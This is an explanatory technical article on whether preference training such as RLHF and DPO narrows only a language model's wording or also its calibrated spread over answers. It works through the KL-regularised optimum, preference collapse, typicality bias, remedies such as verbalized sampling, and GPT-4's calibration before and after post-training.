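# Does preference training destroy a language model's calibrated uncertainty, or only its variety of style?

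## What is the difference between varied wording and calibrated uncertainty?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as models that do only this. Their developers then train them further, in part on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and the resulting assistants give less varied output than the original models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing among the tasks on which researchers have seen this loss of variety.

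It is less clear what has been lost. An assistant may have fewer ways of phrasing the same answer, which makes its writing duller but does little other harm. Or it may put less probability on rival answers, which can be more serious because those probabilities can be informative. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer and 30% on another, and such probabilities match how often answers of that kind turn out right, a user knows how far to trust each. Researchers call this match calibration.

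### How an assistant comes about

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $s$ made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \ldots$,

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts, and each reply is one sample from it. Each stage of training changes that distribution.

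In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token over a very large collection of text. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the collection included web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

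Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts by imitating good responses to example prompts, which developers collect. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but it now applies only to the response tokens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. The language model then generates responses of its own, and training moves it towards high scores while charging it for drifting from its starting point:

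$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how much their distributions differ. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises that difference, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a reward model, by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

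Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check, usually 1 for an output that matches the known answer and 0 for anything else. Because the check doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, RLVR does not count as preference training, which covers RLHF and DPO. It can still narrow a model's answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, point out that this kind of objective favours a single high-reward answer over a set of plausible ones.

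A tuned model is a base model that has had any of this further training to act as an assistant; papers also call such models aligned, instruct, chat or post-trained. The training stages vary between models. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 went through SFT and then RLHF. The assistants in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, with RLHF last, after six rounds of other reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with the assistant of the same name therefore mixes the effects of several stages. Researchers can separate those effects only where the developer has released the model from after each stage, as Olmo 3's developer did.

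### From texts to answers

Probabilities over texts are a poor guide to uncertainty, since one answer has many wordings. A model torn between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain about anything that matters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding up the probabilities of all texts that share a meaning:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the set of texts with that meaning. Doing this for every meaning yields the answer distribution. In their illustration a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, a measure of spread that equals zero when one option holds all the probability, comes to 0.94 over the three texts and to 0.33 over the two answers.

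Nobody can sum over every possible text, so researchers draw samples and group them. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses in the same group if a classifier judged that each implied the other, given the question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses per question, had another language model reduce most of the longer ones to a short answer, and counted how often each answer appeared. Counting does not require access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not disclose.

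Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and draw 100 responses from each of three imaginary models.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 30 | many forms |
| Tuned model A | 70 | 30 | one sentence form |
| Tuned model B | 100 | 0 | many forms |

A has lost the base model's variety of style but kept its distribution over answers. B still varies its wording, but its answers are less spread out than the base model's. Total variation distance measures how far the answer distributions have moved. It is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A is at distance 0 from the base model and B is at 0.3. Counting distinct sentences would make A look like the more damaged of the two, because it measures only wording.

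Karouzos and colleagues found something close to B. They drew 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and measured variety of words separately from variety of meaning (the average distance between numerical representations of the responses). On story prompts, variety of words rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The comparison with B is limited because a story has no correct answer, so a model can keep repeating the same plot without having dropped a hypothesis about the world.

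### Why one question cannot show calibration

One question can't show whether 70% or 100% is the better level of confidence. When asked for the capital of Australia, B correctly answers Canberra every time, while the base model is wrong in three draws out of ten, so B's narrowing looks like an improvement. But a single answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence other than 0 or 1 must be off by some amount, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes. Over ten questions, a model that answers each with confidence 0.7 and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated.

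So calibration is measured over a set of questions. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a base model and a tuned model answer the same 100 questions and favour the same answer to each. Confidence is the share of a model's samples that give the favoured answer.

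| Questions | Favoured answer right | Base confidence | Tuned confidence | Gap, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 35 (70%) | 70% | 90% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 27 (90%) | 90% | 100% | 0.10 |

The base model's calibration error is zero. The tuned model's is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.17. Both models favour the right answer on 72 questions, so a benchmark that scored only the favoured answers would show no difference between them. A model like B, which puts 100% on every favoured answer, would have an error of 0.28.

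A well-known flaw of ECE is that a forecaster who gave every one of these answers 72% confidence would also score a perfect zero, without helping anyone tell good answers from bad. The Brier score fixes this by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It is 0.182 for the base model, 0.202 for the constant forecaster and 0.213 for the tuned model, so the tuned model's confidence is worse than a constant by this measure.

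The same problem appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence signals on 842 questions. After recalibration, the confidence that models stated in words had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among samples. But agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had a better Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy.

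### The favoured answer and all the others

The previous calculation concerned only the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Lane calls calibration for that answer confidence calibration, or top-label calibration, and describes it as the most common form. Full calibration is a stricter requirement that, among all cases in which a model gives the same complete list of probabilities, every answer on the list turns out true as often as its probability implies.

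The difference between calibration on the top answer and calibration on every answer matters when less likely answers are important. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. In a hypothetical group of 100 such patients, 70 have appendicitis, 25 have a kidney stone and 5 have something rarer. A model that puts 70% on appendicitis, 30% on rare conditions and nothing on kidney stones has perfect top-answer calibration, but it would never suggest the test that the 25 patients with kidney stones need. Detecting this error requires checking the probability of every answer. The Canberra example doesn't show the problem because it has only one rival answer.

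Full calibration is very hard to verify because too few cases share the same list of probabilities. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) puts the practical limit at about four or five possible answers. One compromise, class-wise calibration, checks each possible answer separately. In another, Puri and colleagues had models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, then scored all the answers as well as the top one. But most studies of language models, including Nakkiran and colleagues' study, focus on the favoured answer, and a good result there doesn't show whether the second and third answers have the right probabilities.

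Developers rarely publish even the simpler measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### What the spread should match

So far, a 30% share for Sydney has meant a 30% chance that Sydney is right. That reading fits questions of fact, where spread across answers reflects missing knowledge, so a better-informed model should have less of it. B's certainty about Canberra would be fine if B's knowledge justified it.

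*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) argues that when a prompt describes a random process, the best output follows the theoretical distribution. No amount of further knowledge makes "heads" the correct answer to a fair coin toss. Variety alone does not meet this standard. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) asks models for draws from specified distributions and stresses that the samples must fit the target, so a model that returned a wide range of numbers in the wrong proportions would fail.

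In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a player needs to choose moves in an unpredictable order as well as with the right frequencies. The safe strategy plays each move a third of the time, but so does a fixed cycle, and an opponent who notices the cycle can win every round.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes that survey questions about contested opinions have no single correct answer, so researchers compare the model's distribution of answers with the distribution of views in some population. If 30% of a country holds a view, a model that gives that view 30% of the time has matched the country (one of several aims called pluralism), but it has not expressed 30% confidence that the view is true. Collapsing onto one answer may therefore be harmless on a factual question but wrong on a die roll or a survey, and evidence about one kind of spread can't be assumed to apply to another.

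### Where uncertainty can show up

The most direct way to measure a model's uncertainty is to sample its answer to the same question repeatedly. The share of samples that agree on an answer is the model's sampled confidence, which depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own distribution, while lower temperatures favour likely tokens and make any model look surer than it is.

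Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. This stated confidence, given in words or numbers, may not match how often the model gives the same answer when sampled. Model B might answer "Canberra" 100 times out of 100 and still report 70% confidence. *Speak vs. Know* makes the same distinction for opinions, separating the probabilities a model places on survey options from the distribution it writes out when asked. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence was close to uncorrelated with their other signals (a pooled correlation of 0.086) in five models of the Qwen2.5 family. It was also unstable. The models rated their confidence at 90 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they passed on 26.8% of those same high-confidence cases when passing was allowed and wrong answers were penalised.

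The last place to look for uncertainty is in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to response. Researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be right or whether its samples will disagree. If a probe succeeds on a model whose samples never vary, some trace of the uncertainty has survived. But success needs careful interpretation, because the wording of the question alone can be enough to make the prediction. Ghosh and colleagues could predict disagreement from activations in the early layers, before the model had produced any tokens. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, however, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe did at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared.

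## Why would preference training narrow a model's answers?

The RLHF objective balances reward against the KL penalty. For any reward and any penalty weight β, a short formula gives the distribution that maximizes this objective. We can use the formula to work out when preference training should narrow a model's answers and when it should change only their wording.

### The distribution that training aims for

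Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that response. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the RLHF objective gives

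$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The model in training, $\pi$, appears on the right side only in the last KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, which is also the optimum for DPO.

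Papers write the weight differently. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, multiply the reward by $1/c$ instead of multiplying the penalty by β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses λ for $1/\beta$, so a large λ means the same thing as a small β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. They also show that without the KL penalty, the model collapses into a degenerate distribution with all its probability on the top-scoring response, because that maximizes average reward.

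The formula concerns whole texts. Adding up all the wordings of an answer $a$ gives its new probability:

$$p^*(a) \propto p(a) \times \text{average of } \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \text{ over the starting model's wordings of } a$$

Answers keep their old proportions if this average is the same for all of them. The examples below differ only in what the reward depends on. They assume that training starts from the base model, although RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had SFT.

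### When annotators disagree

Suppose the reward depends only on the answer, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic rule for reward scores, the reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1.

| Base model's A/B split | After training, β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
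|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 70/30 | 71/29 | 78/22 | 99/1 |
| 30/70 | 31/69 | 39/61 | 96/4 |
| 5/95 | 5/95 | 7/93 | 75/25 |

In Bayesian terms, setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the annotators' single 60/40 vote as ten separate votes with the same result. If ten such votes had really taken place, they would justify near certainty.

The table reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split in only one cell, where β is 1 and the base model favors neither response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the KL penalty carries the base model's bias into the trained model, even with a perfect reward model. The paper calls the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but disappear, preference collapse. This can happen without a penalty even when annotators split 51/49, and with a penalty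 when the base model gives almost no probability to one of the responses.

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose optimum gives each response exactly the share that the reward model implies. They wrote this condition as a differential equation, and its solution is, apart from terms that make no difference, the entropy of the model's own distribution. The new objective is

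$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\right]$$

and its optimum is proportional to $\exp(r(y))$. A reward gap of 0.405 now gives 60/40 whatever the base model thought.

The base model also keeps the text readable, so dropping it from the objective can lead to nonsense. There are far more meaningless strings of tokens than sensible ones, and a reward model may misjudge nonsense because it learned from ordinary responses. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the entropy term, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is; lower is generally better) was 2,344, against about 7 with the usual KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48. Their practical version therefore applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

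They tested this version by drawing pairs of responses and comparing the tuned model's relative probabilities for each pair with those implied by the reward model. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so the method brings the model closer to the reward model, but a considerable gap remains. The output did not become more varied. In the Llama run with a divergence of 1.57, its entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 after ordinary RLHF. The test also compared whole texts, whose probabilities can differ enormously just because one is longer, so it does not show what happened to the pooled probability of each answer.

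A model that matched its annotators perfectly could still be miscalibrated, because on factual questions it would reproduce their mistakes as often as they make them. Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

### Small gaps and exact ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the argument beyond opinions, to any task with several good responses. They start from the ratio of two responses at the optimum, in which $Z$ cancels:

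$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, if the base model found them equally likely. The trained model would therefore almost always give the better answer, even when the two are nearly equal in reward. On this account, the collapse is the optimal solution to the objective the developers chose, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not prevent it.

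This is consistent with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse, and both results follow from the same formula. The proof shows that the optimum gives every response a probability above zero, provided the base model did. A response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets that condition but will never be sampled in practice.

But if two responses earn exactly the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect, since a correct answer that the base model rarely gives will stay rare compared with other correct answers. It could be an advantage for calibration, because the base model's relative odds for two rival answers should survive training when both earn the same reward.

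When one response has a higher reward but another is more likely under the base model, β determines which one the tuned model favours. In one example, the base model makes the first response about 6.7 times as likely as the second, but the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second 1.0. The tuned model gives them equal probability at β = 0.132. It favours the first response above that value and the second below it.

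### When the reward concerns only style

Annotators also respond to tone, length and layout. The following derivation is original rather than drawn from a paper, though it needs only the formula above. Suppose the reward depends on the style $s$ of a response and not at all on its answer $a$. Then

$$p^*(a) \propto p(a) \sum_s p(s \mid a) \exp\left(\frac{r(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the base model chooses its style independently of its answer, $p(s \mid a)$ is the same for every answer, and so is the whole sum. The sum therefore cancels, leaving the answer distribution unchanged. A model that starts with Canberra at 70% and Sydney at 30%, like imaginary model A from the previous section, keeps those shares no matter how small β is or how completely the wording collapses.

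Style and answer are rarely quite independent, so rewarding a style can also shift the answers. Suppose the base model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and uses confident wording in 80% of its A responses and 40% of its B responses. If the reward favours confident wording, only confident responses remain in the limit of very small β. Confident A responses had 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original probability, and confident B responses had 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Rescaled to sum to 1, that is about 82% A and 18% B. Every response is now worded confidently, and the share giving answer A has risen by about 12 percentage points.

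The shift is limited because the reward can affect the answer only through the style. Here it can at most double the odds of A, since the base model sounds confident in 80% of its A answers and 40% of its B answers. The limit rises as the link between answer and style gets stronger. If the base model sounded confident in only 4% of its B answers, the same collapse in style would produce a split of about 98/2 between A and B. A reward for sounding sure therefore shifts answers most when the base model hedges whenever it gives an unlikely answer.

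Preference training can make a model's stated confidence less accurate even when the frequency of each answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives Sydney in 30 of 100 responses both before and after training, but after training it sounds certain every time. Its sampled confidence in Sydney is still 30%, but without the hedges, readers can no longer tell from its wording when to doubt it. Reward models tend to favour confident language, as a later section discusses.

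### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for the cause in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may choose the more conventional of two responses even when it is no better. As a measure of how conventional a response is, they use its probability under a base model, and they write the reward as

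$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among responses of equal true quality, training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1, which shifts probability toward texts that were already likely. This bias toward likely text breaks ties between the responses, so training no longer preserves the base model's odds as it would if they were exactly tied. If each answer has only one wording, a power of 5 turns 70/30 into $0.7^5$ against $0.3^5$, or about 98.6/1.4.

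The power applies to the probability of each text, and the probabilities of texts that give the same answer are added up only afterwards. If both answers have the same spread of wordings, the result is still 98.6/1.4. But suppose the base model splits A's 70% evenly among ten wordings and always gives B in one stock phrase. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.07, and ten times $0.07^5$ is far less than $0.3^5$, so B has about 99% of the probability after training. Typicality bias can therefore widen the gap between the base model's answers, but it can also reverse their order if the less likely answer has a more standard phrasing.

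The evidence for the bias comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and finds that the response with the higher base-model probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above in base-model probability raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In a second test, across four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of those datasets, so that dataset isn't direct evidence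 about human taste.

Equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, in which case it would be wrong to call the annotators' preference for it a "bias". The model's answers would still narrow, because the formula reflects whatever the reward contains.

The regression used the average log-probability per token, but γ in the formula applies to the log-probability of the whole text. Inserting an α of 0.57 directly into the formula, with β at 0.14, gives a power of about 5. For a 100-token response, the per-token figure has to be divided by 100, which reduces the power to about 1.04 and moves a 70/30 split only to 71/29. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than they support a power as large as 5, except perhaps for answers a few tokens long.

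### Asking for a distribution

The paper is named after its remedy, verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. This should work because a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for several options is a varied list. If the model can also state roughly how likely each option was before tuning, the user recovers some of the base model's spread.

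The results below are averages over several commercial and open models. Diversity is a percentage that measures the difference in meaning between responses.

| Test | One response at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Open questions, share of valid answers given | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
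| Die rolls, KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Factual questions, accuracy of the top answer | 0.310 | 0.313 | 0.329 |

Asking for probabilities helped in every row, but on jokes, open questions and dice, most of the gain came from asking for a list. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because a list of five die rolls without repeats will look close to uniform.

A varied list can hide a lack of variety between runs. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times in 100. With verbalized sampling, it produced five lists of 20 answers, which together covered 20 states and included California 5 times. These totals are what one would get if the model had listed the same 20 states each time. That would fit the theory behind the method rather well, but a user who ran the prompt again would get no new states.

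On 300 items from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, the extra variety did not reduce accuracy. The test did not compare the stated probabilities with how often answers were right, so it does not show whether the model was calibrated.

### Why training can collapse even a tie

According to the formula, equally rewarded answers keep their base proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a prompt that asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. These runs went past the optimum, which would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

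Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. They study an idealised learner that adjusts the probabilities of a few outcomes so as to increase average reward, with no KL penalty. The odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, because a learner gets more practice at whatever it does more often.

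Suppose a model gives right answer A with probability 0.5, another right answer B with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Right answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.2 over the average. Training pushes each answer up by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows even though A is no better, and the larger lead makes the next push more unequal.

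Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but that claim needs some qualification. If A and B were the only outcomes, both advantages would be zero and nothing would move, so the mechanism requires a worse alternative. In the task with 1 and 2, badly formatted outputs could have been that alternative. The drift also slows as the wrong answer disappears. They say that their equation holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective is expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the tie intact. Their analysis does explain how training can leave a tie badly unbalanced when the penalty is weak.

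Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage of being common. The rule for each outcome's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

In the example, the push is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for the wrong answer. B's probability rises until A and B settle at 50% each. More generally, each outcome ends with a probability proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues built the correction into GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and scores each against the others. In a two-dimensional grid game with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four. The correction reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028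 to 0.003. With four dimensions, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the reward in another way. It picks the acceptable response that is most likely under the base model and gives every other acceptable response a bonus that exactly offsets its lower base probability. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often. In a test on creative questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the better of two versions of MARA gave 4.62 distinct kinds of response on average, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the model before training. However, the average distance in meaning between responses was still lower than before training.

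Neither remedy is designed to restore calibrated uncertainty. MARA is meant to give equal probability to every answer that scores above a threshold. If annotators accepted both appendicitis and a kidney stone as good answers about the patient in the previous section, the target would be an even split, even though one condition was nearly three times as common. Inverse probability scaling depends on the absolute size of the rewards, but with preference data the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between them. Rewards of 0.405 and 0 imply the same 60/40 preference as rewards of 10.405 and 10, but the first pair would lead to a 100/0 split and the second to 51/49. The method is therefore better suited to automatic checks, where a score of zero has a meaning, than to rewards learned from preferences.

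### Other assumptions that real training breaks

The formula assumes that the model can represent the optimal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when it can't, for tasks where each output is either valid or invalid. Among the distributions the model can represent, one might spread its probability over many valid answers but produce an invalid one 2% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model. Another might always give the same valid answer, at a divergence of 3. With β = 0.1, the varied distribution scores 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 and the repetitive one 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. With β = 0.001, the repetitive one scores higher, 0.997 to 0.9795. When β is small enough, a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, even if the optimal distribution that the model can't represent is varied.

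The formula also accounts for every possible response, while real training learns only from the responses it samples. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with about a 3.5% probability of producing it, learned the task after a delay of about 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for getting close, models could learn behaviour that they had almost never shown before. Training with a simple right-or-wrong reward can therefore fail to reinforce a rare but correct answer because the model never samples it, whatever probability the optimum assigns to it.

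Developers also tend to stop training well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the bias by keeping the model nearer to its starting point, but the target stays the same. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore be pushing their models away from the starting point with quite different strength.

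Finally, the formula describes prompts for which training supplies a reward. On a question that was never in training, the tuned model has to generalise from what it learned on other questions. It might have learned which answers are better, or simply to put more probability on whichever answer it already favours, and we can't determine which from the formula.

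## Does preference training damage calibration on questions of fact?

The best-known measurement of calibration on factual questions is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-4 before and after post-training.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI used part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, it recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It sorted these probabilities into bins and counted how often the options in each bin were correct. The calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The post-trained model's probabilities were further off between 60% and 90% than between 10% and 40%.

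On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, so tuning had not made the model worse at choosing answers.

An error of 0.074 is large for a model that is right about 85% of the time. The measure covers all four options, three of which are always wrong, so even a model that put 100% on one option every time and was right 85% of the time would have an error of only 0.075. The same model would have an error of 0.15 if only its chosen answers counted. OpenAI did not report accuracy on the questions it used for the plots, but the base model scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole.

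Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call OpenAI's plots a notable exception to the lack of calibration figures in developers' reports. But the plots cover one model and one benchmark, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training between them, so they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Calibration can also differ on other questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a 2023 study of US medical licensing questions, found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The study had no base model for comparison, but it shows that two tuned models can differ greatly in how overconfident they are.

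### Why a base model should be calibrated

A model is not trained to report its confidence during pretraining, yet its error can be as low as 0.007. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next.

Take all the questions on which a model puts 70% of its probability on its favoured answer, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by following a simple rule. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it should scale down every wording of the favoured answer until they add up to 60%, and scale up everything else to match. This costs a little when the favoured answer is right and gains more when it is wrong. The average saving per question is

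$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

In general, a correction of this kind multiplies the probability of every text that gives the favoured answer by $e^{w}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponent $w$ depends only on the model's confidence in that answer, and is about −0.44 in the example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its favoured answers if and only if no such correction would lower its loss.

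The argument then has to assume that pretraining does not miss improvements that are easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial theoretical support for this assumption, but they point out that developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about accuracy, and some of their classifiers are badly overconfident.

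How easy the correction is to learn depends on the question. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust its first token, before it has written the rest of the sentence. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up answering Paris, which doesn't require working out whether Paris is correct. Given such estimates at every step, the correction needs only a little extra computation.

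The argument also requires questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, because the text people write often supports the wrong answer.

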